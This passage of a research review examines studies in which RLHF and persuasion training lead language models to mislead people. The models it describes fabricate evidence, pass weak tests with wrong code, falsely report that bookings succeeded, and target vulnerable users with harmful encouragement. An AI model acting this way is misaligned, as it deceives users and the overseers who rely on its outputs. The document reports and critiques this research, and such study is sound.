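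Wen and colleagues used two small models of about seven billion parameters each, Llama-2-7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programming. They first trained both to imitate good answers, then optimised them with PPO. People judged outputs from before and after the PPO step on 250 questions per task.

### Approval rose and accuracy did not

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
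|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three cases. With the general reward it fell by 1.8 points.

Wen and colleagues computed the false positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Otherwise, training could have raised the rate by fixing the easy questions and leaving the hard ones, even if wrong answers had become no more convincing. Each rate is based on about 100 questions, so increases of 18 to 24 points are unlikely to be due to sampling error.

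The reported figures can show whether more errors got through, which a higher false positive rate alone does not establish. Let *a* be the change in the share of answers that are wrong but approved, and *b* the change in the share that are right but rejected. With the general reward, the evaluators' error rate rose by 7.4 points, so a + b = 7.4. The approval rate equals the share of answers that are right, plus the share wrongly approved, minus the share wrongly rejected. Correctness fell by 1.8 points and approval rose by 9.4, so −1.8 + a − b = 9.4. Solving the two equations gives a = 9.3 and b = −1.9. In every 100 answers, evaluators approved about nine more wrong ones than before and rejected about two fewer right ones.

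For programming, the same calculation gives about 14 more undetected errors per 100 programs if correctness did not change. That increase shrinks by half an error for each percentage point that correctness rose. In this experiment, then, the person checking the output was worse off after training.

Training the model also led evaluators to approve wrong answers with 100% confidence more often on the reading task. On the programming task, the increase was mostly in wrong approvals made with 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues suggest that the evaluators knew the problems were hard and hesitated to declare any program free of bugs.

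### Checks on the evaluators and on the reward

A few easily misled evaluators could have produced these averages, so Wen and colleagues compared each person's error rate on the two versions. It rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reading reward, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming. A statistical test of the average increase gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049. The programming result is only just below the usual 0.05 threshold because few programmers took part.

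People also did not seem to try less hard with the trained models. The programmers spent an average of 558 seconds on each program, compared with 540 before training, and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. The readers used all three minutes in both conditions, but time is a poor measure of their effort because the limit would hide any difference.

As a control, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for true correctness. A reading answer earned the reward only if it was the right choice, and a program only if it passed every test. People then judged a random 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than with the imperfect rewards. Whether reinforcement learning makes wrong outputs much more convincing therefore depends on what it rewards.

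The control shows less clearly why this happened. On the reading task, the true reward depended only on the answer chosen, so training did nothing to improve the arguments. They remained unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure. A reward for correct answers with good explanations might have produced more persuasive errors than this control did. On programs, evaluators became more confident and their confidence matched the facts better, which is more encouraging for people who check code.

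### How wrong programs passed new tests

The programming result bears most directly on shared blind spots, because Wen and colleagues measured how closely the training reward matched the verdicts of the people who later judged the programs. The reward, which was based on passing two easy tests, had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts. That was higher than the correlation between true correctness and the verdicts (0.49) and almost as high as the correlation between two evaluators' verdicts on the same program (0.63).

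The evaluators wrote new tests that the model had never encountered, rather than reusing the two from training. Even so, Wen and colleagues found wrong programs from the trained model that passed all of an evaluator's three to five tests, whereas wrong programs from the earlier model typically failed the first. One evaluator was 100% confident in a program that passed all four of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's.

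Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict the tests people write. A simpler possible explanation is that easy tests resemble one another, so a program that handles small, ordinary inputs will pass most of them, whoever writes them. Training favoured programs that pass a weak check, and people who checked in the same way then approved them. The evaluators could run any test they liked, but this did not help much because they chose similarly easy ones.

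The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions, the small named pieces programmers usually divide their code into, and more branches and nested loops. In one comparison, evaluators could read the earlier model's program well enough to see that it missed a condition, so they rejected it without running anything. The trained model's program passed 32.6% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.1% for the earlier model's. But evaluators struggled to follow it, so they relied on three tests of their own and approved it when it passed all three.

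Evaluators also used shortcuts when reading code, often looking first for lines that could fail on extreme inputs. In one problem, the program had to determine whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a queue. The earlier model's program looked up the two previous customers without checking that there were any, and evaluators spotted this immediately. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it had no such line and passed five tests.

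### How wrong answers about a text became convincing

On the reading task, both versions of the model made up evidence, but the earlier version's was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. On a question about free access to scientific journals, the trained model defended the wrong choice by quoting statistics about the British and American economies that Wen and colleagues classify as fabricated. The evaluator agreed, citing the statistics as a reason.

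Real quotations could mislead as well. One question was whether the Belphins, characters in a science-fiction story, are robots or an alien race. The trained model chose the wrong answer, aliens, and supported it with selected passages. An evaluator wrote that the model had provided the evidence needed. The passages were all in the story, so checking them against the text would not have revealed the error. To see it, the evaluator needed the parts that the model left out.

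The trained model's arguments were also more consistent. In one example, the earlier version began by defending one choice and ended by defending the other, and an evaluator noticed. The trained version usually defended the same choice throughout, and its mistakes in reasoning were subtler. When an answer is wrong, a consistent argument gives evaluators one less clue to the error.

### What "unintended" means

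Wen and colleagues call it *unintended sophistry* when a model becomes better at convincing people of wrong answers without its developers intending it. They contrast this with experiments that produce deception on purpose, such as by instructing a model to deceive or training it on harmful examples.

They also tried to detect it with a method that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The method had been developed on a model that researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared. It separated that model's good and bad outputs almost perfectly, scoring 99.3% where guessing would give 50%. On the trained programming model, it was hardly better than guessing. One possible explanation is that there was no deception to find, since a model can produce a program that passes easy tests and fails hard ones without any internal sign that the program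 is wrong.

Much of the paper's importance depends on its claim that the effect was unintended. Wen and colleagues say they used a standard form of RLHF and harmless, ordinary practices, so similar effects should appear elsewhere. Others interpreted the result the same way. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical analysis of how rewards shape language models, cites the 9.4-point rise in approval and the 1.8-point fall in correctness as evidence that RLHF made the model better at convincing people but no better at the task.

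### Faults in the reading experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, questioned whether the training was standard. They had planned to repeat the experiment with AI feedback and began by rerunning the original code for the reading task with the general reward. As in the original experiment, the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly.

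They then noticed that their trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The original starting model already chose B in 88.5% of cases. With two choices per question, a model that always picks the same letter is right about half the time. The original reading model was right about 52% of the time before reinforcement learning and about 50% afterwards, so its accuracy stayed close to the level of guessing.

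The cause was in the code, which gave the model only the first 482 tokens of each story during training, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one was enough to determine the answer unambiguously. It judged that the shortened version was not enough for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. With the full story, GPT-4o answered 95% and 92% of these questions correctly, so it was a reasonable judge of them. The standard was strict, however, and a model could still have made an educated guess at some of the questions that failed it.

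The reward model had even less information. It received the question, the two choices, and the answering model's answer and argument, but no part of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text. The task-specific reward model had learned from the same incomplete information. The answering model therefore faced no penalty for making up a quotation, and it often lacked the information to find a real one that settled the question.

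Wen and colleagues' paper does not discuss either restriction. A table in its appendix omits the story from the reward model's inputs, so a careful reader could have suspected that the reward model did not see it. But the table also omits the story from the trained model's inputs, though that model did receive the beginning of it.

These faults put the reward model in much the same position as the rater in Lang and colleagues' analysis, who sees only a log file. But a company training a model to answer questions about documents would normally let both the model and its judge see the documents.

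### What happened when the critics repaired the setup

Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with three changes. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts. They also changed the instructions so that the model reasoned before it answered and the reward model received a note of which quotations actually appeared in the story.

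Because they had changed three things at once, they also ran an ablation, an experiment that reverses one change to isolate its effect. They kept the new model and the new instructions but shortened the story again and hid it from the reward model.

| Run | Language model | Access to the story | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | Llama 2 | Beginning for the model, none for the reward model | about 52% → about 50% |
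| All three changes | Llama 3.1 | Full story for both | 49% → 72% |
| Ablation | Llama 3.1 | Beginning for the model, none for the reward model | little better than guessing |

The last two rows compare the same model, given the same instructions, with and without the story. Training taught it to answer correctly when the story was included, but it learned little otherwise. This strongly supports the view that missing information caused the lack of improvement in the original experiment.

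The ablation gives less support to another of the critics' claims. In their summary, Chandna and colleagues attribute all the reward hacking in the original setup to the missing information, and they define reward hacking as a rise in reward together with a fall in accuracy. But the information was also missing in the ablation, and accuracy did not fall. The original fall must therefore have depended partly on the older model or the older instructions. Chandna and colleagues did not test these two separately, but they argue that the original result is fragile either way, since it would vanish with a different model or with slightly more realistic instructions.

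Wen and colleagues' finding also does not depend on a fall in accuracy, which was only 1.8 points. Their main result was that approval rose while accuracy did not. The ablation, with accuracy close to guessing, could have produced the same pattern. Only having people judge the answers could settle that, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study.

The repaired run has the same gap. Accuracy rose to 72%, but nobody measured what share of the remaining errors would have fooled a reader. That share, the false positive rate, could have gone up, as it did in every version of the invented example in the previous section. Suppose it had risen as in the original run, from 46.7% to 70.2%. Before training, 51 of every 100 answers were wrong, and readers would have accepted about 24 of them. After training, 28 were wrong, and readers would have accepted about 20. The false positive rate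 would have had to pass 85% before readers accepted more wrong answers than they did before training. The repaired experiment therefore removes the evidence of harm for this task, though readers might still have caught a smaller share of the errors.

### What the critics did not test

Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings. A single run with full stories took eight high-end graphics processors about three days, and they could do only one run at a time. They expect the task-specific reward to have the same problem because its reward model also wasn't given the story. That inference seems safe.

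Chandna and colleagues examined the programming setup without retraining the model. Its code also cut off long inputs, removing part of the problem description in roughly 30–35% of cases. It limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code with fewer helper functions. This offers an innocent explanation for some of the loss in readability that Wen and colleagues observed. But most problem descriptions were complete, and the reward calculation did run the programs. Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming effect.

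The critics also accept the general argument that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in real products trained on user feedback. They dispute the size of the effect in this experiment and its use as evidence about ordinary training on paid raters' judgements.

### The reply, and how far it goes

Wen and colleagues replied in the first published version of the critique. On intention, they say they built flaws into the rewards to imitate flawed human supervision. They did not instruct the models to deceive, train them on examples of deception or reward deception directly. They argue that an exploitable reward does not by itself make the resulting behaviour intentional, and that the reward's flaws differ enough from those of real evaluators to call the effect on people unintended. They describe the work as a *model organism*, a system that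 researchers build to study a problem under controlled conditions. They also grant that intention is a matter of degree and that people may disagree about what counts as intentional.

On realism, they say that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that many companies cannot afford long inputs, though leading laboratories may. They hid the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document, and earlier studies had also used judges who could not see the whole text.

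The reply's strongest point is that a misleading model can arise without anyone intending it, since a company could easily train on a reward model that cannot check facts. Its defence of hiding the story from the reward model is weaker. As Chandna and colleagues point out, judges in the earlier work had help, such as a debate between two sides or a tool that confirmed quotations. Even a hurried rater can look up one or two claims, while this reward model could look up none. Shortening the stories for the model is harder still to defend as an example of flawed supervision, because it restricts the model's input and has nothing to do with its judge. "Model organism" is a fair description of the experiment, but the paper presented it as an example of standard practice.

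### What the experiment still supports

The human measurements stand, because Chandna and colleagues found no fault with the evaluators or their verdicts. People did approve many more wrong answers from the trained models. One of the faults, that the judge used in training could not see the story, makes the reading result more striking. Training had optimised the arguments for that judge, but they also worked on evaluators who had the story in front of them. Having the evidence at hand gave people with three minutes and a long text much less protection than one might expect.

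The reading result is weak evidence about RLHF in general. It shows what can happen when a model lacks the information to answer correctly and its judge lacks the information to notice. Some real tasks are like this, especially when an AI system does work that nobody sees. But the repaired run suggests that training mostly improves answers to questions about a document that both the model and the judge can read.

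The programming result is better evidence for a shared blind spot. Its reward closely matched how people judged, the evaluators could run the code, and the known faults probably explain only part of the effect. But only ten people took part, and the raters were simulated by a rule modelled on a pilot study of the evaluators, which built the similarity between raters and choosers into the experiment. The result therefore shows what happens if the two groups check in the same way, but not how often they do.

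A more recent experiment suggests that weak tests do not always have this effect. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained three small coding models on 250 short Python exercises. One copy of each model was rewarded for passing the exercises' ordinary tests, about three per exercise. Another copy was rewarded for passing about a hundred extra tests instead. Everything else was the same.

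The ordinary tests rewarded some bad code. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs from the main model that were rewarded but failed the extra tests, and about 48% were wrong. The rest were not confirmed errors, because the extra tests also have faults. During training, the frequency of false positives stayed level in two of the models and fell in the third. The models had already produced the same wrong programs before training. After 400 training steps, the main model's two copies differed by only 0.2 percentage points on new exercises.

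Zhang's results fit the idealised account in the previous section, in which training only changes how often a model gives answers it could already give. They also show that the share of errors that pass a weak check need not grow. Several differences could explain why Wen and colleagues saw a stronger effect. They rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, a much weaker check than an exercise's whole set of ordinary tests. Their problems were also harder, with a correct solution in only about 35% of cases before reinforcement learning, so a program just good enough to pass the easy tests may often have been the best the model could find. Zhang's models were smaller, at 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and no people judged their programs. Neither experiment therefore shows how large the effect would be in a leading company's coding assistant, which learns from far better tests and solves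 far more of the problems.

The evaluators' situation also matches some live choosers better than others. They judged one output at a time as right or wrong, like a programmer accepting or rejecting a single suggestion, and never chose among several. Seeing several outputs can help when they disagree, because a reader who sees arguments for different answers knows that at least one is wrong. The outputs would rarely have disagreed on the reading task, at least in the version that Chandna and colleagues reproduced. A model that picks the same letter 98% of the time would have offered four arguments for the same answer, leaving the reader to pick the best written.

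## Other experiments that train models to win approval or persuade

Several other teams have trained language models to please or persuade an audience. None of them repeated Wen and colleagues' central measurement, in which people judged a model's answers to problems with known solutions before and after the model was trained. But most of the teams that checked truthfulness found a similar pattern, in which the models won more approval or changed more minds and also made more false or misleading statements. These results are limited evidence about ordinary RLHF because some of the studies rewarded changes of opinion, which few developers aim for, and many used another language model in place of a human judge.

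### Rewards from the users of real products

The cases closest to ordinary RLHF come from companies that trained on their own users' reactions. People can attach a heart emoji to a reply from Meta's chatbot, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts and combined it with two others, for helpfulness and safety, built from expert annotators' judgements. Randomly chosen users then received one of three versions of the chatbot, trained with no weight, a small weight or a larger weight on hearts.

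The larger weight raised the rate of hearts by 28% and lowered the helpfulness reward model's average score by 16%. The small weight raised the rate of hearts by about 10% and lowered the score by 4%. The replies became more cheerful but did not get longer. Users often give a heart to a friendly farewell, and the version with the larger weight began to say goodbye in the middle of conversations, sometimes on every turn. Han and colleagues did not see these repeated goodbyes with the small weight.

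Users can see that a chatbot keeps saying goodbye, so this is not a blind spot. The reward model for hearts had a less visible weakness that matters more here. It was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, so keeping the chatbot accurate depended on the other two rewards. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where there is often no fact to check.

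OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a more serious failure, an April 2025 update that led GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, to validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

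OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode does not isolate the effect of user ratings. It gives clearer evidence about whether people could notice the flaw. Before the release, a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI relied on the users' reaction and released the model.

### Why feedback from users is easier to exploit

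A paid rater usually judges a conversation that someone else had, and the model has no information about who that rater will be. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training can then favour only the tricks that work on raters in general. A user's messages, by contrast, reveal opinions, worries and habits, and the same person then rates the reply, so a model can learn to please different kinds of user in different ways. It can do the same with paid raters who hold the conversations themselves.

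Users also rate replies differently from annotators, who follow guidelines. Users may prefer validation to correction or rate bad advice before its harm appears, and a few may reward harmful replies on purpose. When a company trains on user ratings, the raters and the people choosing among the deployed model's outputs come from the same population, so both groups share any blind spot that is common among users.

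Williams and colleagues simulated training on user feedback. Language models played users who gave positive or negative ratings, and a small, safety-trained Llama model learned from these ratings over several rounds. In one setting, the assistant tries to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to talk the user out of the trip, or to carry on as if it had not yet tried. Lang and colleagues' analysis of hidden errors predicts this kind of behaviour. In other settings, the assistant learned to agree with extreme political opinions, and to encourage drug use, theft or violence when the user wanted encouragement.

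Most people would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging a drug habit, so Williams and colleagues made users who would reward it rare. Each conversation came with background about the user. In 2% of cases this described someone gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and only these users rewarded harmful encouragement. The trained model gave them that encouragement and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It still learned to target these users when the background did not call them gullible.

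The idealised formula for RLHF helps explain why a vulnerable minority of 2% is enough. It reweights the possible answers to each prompt separately, so if the prompt shows what kind of user is asking, the sensible ratings from the other 98% don't affect the answers that vulnerable users get.

This targeting is hard to detect. When 2% of the users in training were vulnerable, the model scored the same after training as before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training improved scores on such tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, however, the assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead steered users away from booking, which is harder to recognise as a fault.

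Williams and colleagues used only simulated users and wrote the instructions that made them reward bad behaviour. The experiment therefore shows how training responds to exploitable feedback, not how common such feedback is. They acknowledge that one setting, in which users always have a good experience after choosing a harmful activity, is unrealistic. For evidence from real people, they point to Wen and colleagues' experiment. They reason that if a model can learn to mislead evaluators it has no information about, it should learn to mislead users more easily. Critics later found faults in that experiment, which weakens this support.

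### Claims that stop following beliefs

A model may make a false claim because it lacks the right information, or because it has learned that the claim pleases people. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to separate these causes. The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true. In their main test, a shopping assistant advises a customer who can see only the prices of three products. The customer wants a particular feature, such as 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues varied what the assistant knew about the cheapest product and recorded how often it claimed that the product had the feature:

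| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

They then compared the model's claims with its beliefs. They measured a belief by asking a multiple-choice question and recording the probability that the model gave to the statement being true. Their index of indifference to truth is

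index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between beliefs and claims. If the model always claims what it believes, r is close to 1 and the index is close to 0. A model that consistently claims the opposite of what it believes also scores close to 0, because a liar's claims still depend on the truth. The index approaches 1 when claims have nothing to do with beliefs. It rose by 0.285 after RLHF. The model's beliefs seemed to remain about as accurate as before, but they had much less influence on what it told the customer.

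The trained models came from an earlier paper by the same team, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). They were trained with standard RLHF, except that a larger Llama model played the customer and gave its feedback before learning whether the purchase met its needs. Real people did little better at spotting the problem. Participants who shopped with a model trained this way rated the conversation 3.74 out of 5 on average, although by the researchers' measure their decisions left them worse off than buying nothing. The test did not include the model from before RLHF, so it cannot show how much of the harm came from training.

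The shopping assistant also used more misleading language of several kinds, as judged by another AI model. The largest increase was in paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. After RLHF, paltering harmed customers' decisions more than any other kind of misleading language. Customers would not catch it by checking every statement, much as evaluators in the reading experiment could not catch a wrong answer built on real quotations.

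Misleading language increased by only about 4–10% in two broader tests that covered many kinds of assistant and political questions, compared with 27–58% in the shopping test. The shopping test is harsh because the customer can learn about the products only from the assistant. People also disagreed a great deal about which texts contained these kinds of misleading language, so the false claims in the table are stronger evidence than the counts of paltering.

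### When persuasion is the goal

Ordinary RLHF produces persuasive errors as a side effect. Other researchers have deliberately trained models to persuade, which shows what stronger pressure in that direction can do. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people who chose between pairs of texts, and the models learned to imitate the winners. The pairwise comparisons resemble those in RLHF, but the audience chose as customers, voters or social media users rather than judging which answer was better.

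Another AI model then checked for misrepresentation and disinformation. Both became more common in most cases, but usually from a low starting point. The largest reported increase was in one model's social media posts, where disinformation rose 189%, from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. In the other model's posts, disinformation fell from 7.8% to as little as 5.5%, even though the simulated audience liked the posts more than before.

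El and Zou also tested one result on people, who preferred a trained model's sales pitches to the original model's in 56% of 925 comparisons. The share of these pitches containing misrepresentation rose only from 2.3% to 2.6%, so falsehoods can explain very little of that preference.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger tests with people. Nearly 77,000 British adults rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale. Most then discussed an issue with an AI model instructed to persuade them, and all rated the statements again. An AI model with web search checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims from these conversations, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

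One method worked much like best-of-N selection. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move. At each turn, it picked the most promising of at least 12 possible replies. Another method trained the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. The table shows the effects of both methods on two Llama models, along with two other comparisons:

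| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks each reply | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Model imitates persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Model receives an instruction to use fabricated information | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

The last row suggests that false claims are not in themselves more persuasive. The best predictor of persuasion was how many checkable claims a model made, whether true or false. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that each additional claim moved opinions by about 0.3 points. Models that made the most claims also tended to get more of them wrong, so inaccuracy was probably a by-product of supplying more information. People still heard about one inaccurate claim in an average conversation, and between six and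 seven in the conditions that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive.

The comparison between versions of GPT-4o is closest to ordinary practice, because OpenAI presumably did not train the newer version to change political opinions. But the company's methods are not public, so the comparison cannot show whether human preferences caused the loss of accuracy. Selection by a reward model also increased persuasion much less for commercial models than for the Llama models. For commercial models, it had no detectable effect in one experiment and added 0.8 points in another. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models' replies vary less, which leaves the reward model less to choose from.

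### Imitation and preference training compared

A smaller study found almost the reverse of the result for the Llama models. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model in three stages. They trained it first on conspiracy websites, which overcame its remaining tendency to refuse requests for persuasive text, then on persuasive arguments, and finally with a form of preference training related to direct preference optimization. In the final stage, each comparison paired two arguments for the same claim, and the preferred one had shifted people's opinions more in an earlier Anthropic experiment.

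The team then had 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues. Imitating persuasive arguments increased the average change in attitude by 73% over the conspiracy stage alone. Preference training added almost nothing (a standardised difference of 0.03, where 0.2 conventionally counts as small). Texts from GPT-4 moved opinions no more than neutral texts did, even though GPT-4 was instructed to persuade and given personal information about each reader.

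The null result for preference training is weaker than it looks because the preference pairs came from the same dataset as the arguments in the previous stage, so they may have contained little new information. Dalmiere and colleagues also acknowledge that a non-significant difference does not prove the two models equally persuasive. Imitation worked here and not for Hackenburg and colleagues, perhaps because a model just trained on conspiracy websites had more to gain from good arguments than one already trained for ordinary conversation. Dalmiere and colleagues measured attitudes rather than accuracy, so their study does not show whether the more persuasive texts were also less truthful. It does show that preference training can leave persuasiveness almost unchanged, even when the preferences are for persuasive text.

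### Persuading a simulated juror

The sharpest fall in truthfulness occurred in a study whose setup differs greatly from ordinary RLHF. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), small Qwen models acted as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Each model received a fixed list of evidence and had three turns to convince a juror, played by a larger Qwen model. The reward was the increase in the juror's stated probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for correct formatting, whether or not the argument was honest.

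When a juror initially put the probability of guilt at 10%, the smaller prosecutor raised it by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 after. Over the same training, invented evidence rose from about one claim per trial to more than six. Honest methods such as logical appeals were also associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, so training did not need to favour dishonesty, but the reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest methods.

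The prosecutor models may have believed some of these inventions. Wei and colleagues showed them fabricated claims and asked whether each was an accurate fact about the case. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising the fabrications, and they did worse still when asked in the role of prosecutor. The shopping assistant in *Machine Bullshit*, by contrast, seemed to keep its beliefs but stop reporting them. A reward that ignores truth may therefore make a model both less truthful and less able to tell what is true.

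No person judged these arguments, and some of the tactics may work only on a simulated juror. One trained model wrote "I urge you to update your belief", which fits a juror that reports its belief as a number after every turn but would sound odd to a person. The growth in fabrication is therefore better evidence about the effects of training on an outcome alone than about what convinces people.

Wei and colleagues also tested several remedies. Explaining the forbidden tactics and training on honest examples helped at first, but the benefit faded during reinforcement learning. Subtracting a penalty for each type of dishonest or coercive tactic cut their use by more than half, though the models became only moderately more persuasive. This penalty works like the correction that Shapira and colleagues derived for sycophancy, and it was practical here because a judge could compare every claim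 with a fixed list of evidence. When the team trained models to recognise fabricated evidence while still rewarding persuasion alone, the models became almost perfect at recognising it but used about as many dishonest and coercive tactics as before.

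## Why a second judgement with the same weaknesses adds little

Suppose that raters accept 30% of a model's errors and that the person who later chooses among its outputs also accepts 30%. The share that gets past both is as low as 9% (30% × 30%) only if the chooser is no more likely to accept errors the raters accepted than errors they caught. Engineers of safety-critical software faced the same problem in the 1980s, when they hoped that separately written programs would rarely fail together.

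### The share of errors that pass two judges

Let a(i) be the probability that a rater accepts error i as right, and b(i) the probability that a live chooser accepts it. If the two judge separately, the error gets past both with probability a(i) × b(i). Averaging over all the errors a model makes gives:

share of errors that both accept = (average of a) × (average of b) + Cov(a, b)

The covariance is positive if raters and the chooser tend to accept the same errors. Suppose half of a model's errors are plain and half are subtle, and each judge accepts 10% of the plain errors and 90% of the subtle ones. Each then accepts 50% overall. If their judgements were independent, 25% of errors would pass both, but the true figure is 41%, because 81% of the subtle errors get through. A second judge with the opposite weaknesses, who accepts 90% of the plain errors and 10% of the subtle ones, would also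 accept 50% overall, but only 9% of errors would pass both judges.

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, apply this formula to people who look for faults in programs. Their data come from an experiment with two simulated railway signalling programs, each containing eight planted faults. Twenty-seven computer science students looked for the faults by reading the code, and 36 looked for them by running tests. From the share of each group that missed each fault, Littlewood and colleagues calculated how many faults would get past two people working separately:

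| Pair | Both miss, program 1 | Both miss, program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two code readers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One code reader and one tester | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if their misses were independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

The mixed pair does best on both programs, although testers alone missed more faults than code readers alone. On the second program, the pair does better than it would if readers and testers missed faults independently. The two groups struggled with different faults in that program. Testers missed one fault 94% of the time, compared with 15% for readers, while readers missed another 81% of the time, compared with 28% for testers.

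Some of the planted faults concerned labels that describe which way trains may move over a section of track. Engineers at real signalling companies had made mistakes both when they wrote such labels and when they checked a colleague's. In the experiment, code readers missed 70% of these faults and testers missed 29%. The exact percentages mean little because there were only 16 faults in total, but the label faults show a weakness that authors and checkers share.

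Preference training works like a softer version of the first judgement, because it reweights errors instead of removing them. With w = e^(βr), the weight in the idealised formula for RLHF, the result for a single prompt is:

chooser's false positive rate after training = average of b + Cov(w, b) / average of w

The averages and the covariance are taken over the base policy's errors. The rate rises whenever training favours the errors the chooser tends to accept, as in the earlier example with three kinds of answer.

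### Programs written separately fail together

In multi-version programming, several teams write the same program without consulting one another, and the system uses the output that most of the versions agree on. Two programs failing on the same input is like two judges accepting the same error. The method is very reliable if failures are independent, since three programs that each fail on one in a thousand inputs would all fail together on one in a billion.

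In the best-known test of that assumption, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification. The programs had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran all 27 on a million more.

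The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 127 or so expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Programmers at both universities made the same mistakes, so a common teacher cannot explain them. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and did not think the specification was to blame.

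Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already put that idea into mathematical form. They define the difficulty of an input as the share of all the programs that people might write for the task that would fail on it. If two programs come from this population at random, then:

probability that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

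This is the covariance formula for two judges with identical weaknesses, since the covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which is rarely true. Programs therefore tend to fail together even if their programmers never speak to each other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty, so a covariance replaces the variance, and it can be small or negative.

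Having raters and live choosers work separately is not enough, because they can still miss the same errors. When a company trains on its own users' ratings, a second judgement by those users does not reduce the variance of the error. Recruiting raters from elsewhere helps only if they find different errors hard to see.

Redundancy can still be worth having. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that when Knight and Leveson took majority votes among groups of three programs, the groups were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. But some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

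### The same test with AI programmers

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests. On a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times. If failures had been independent, the expected number would have been about 115.

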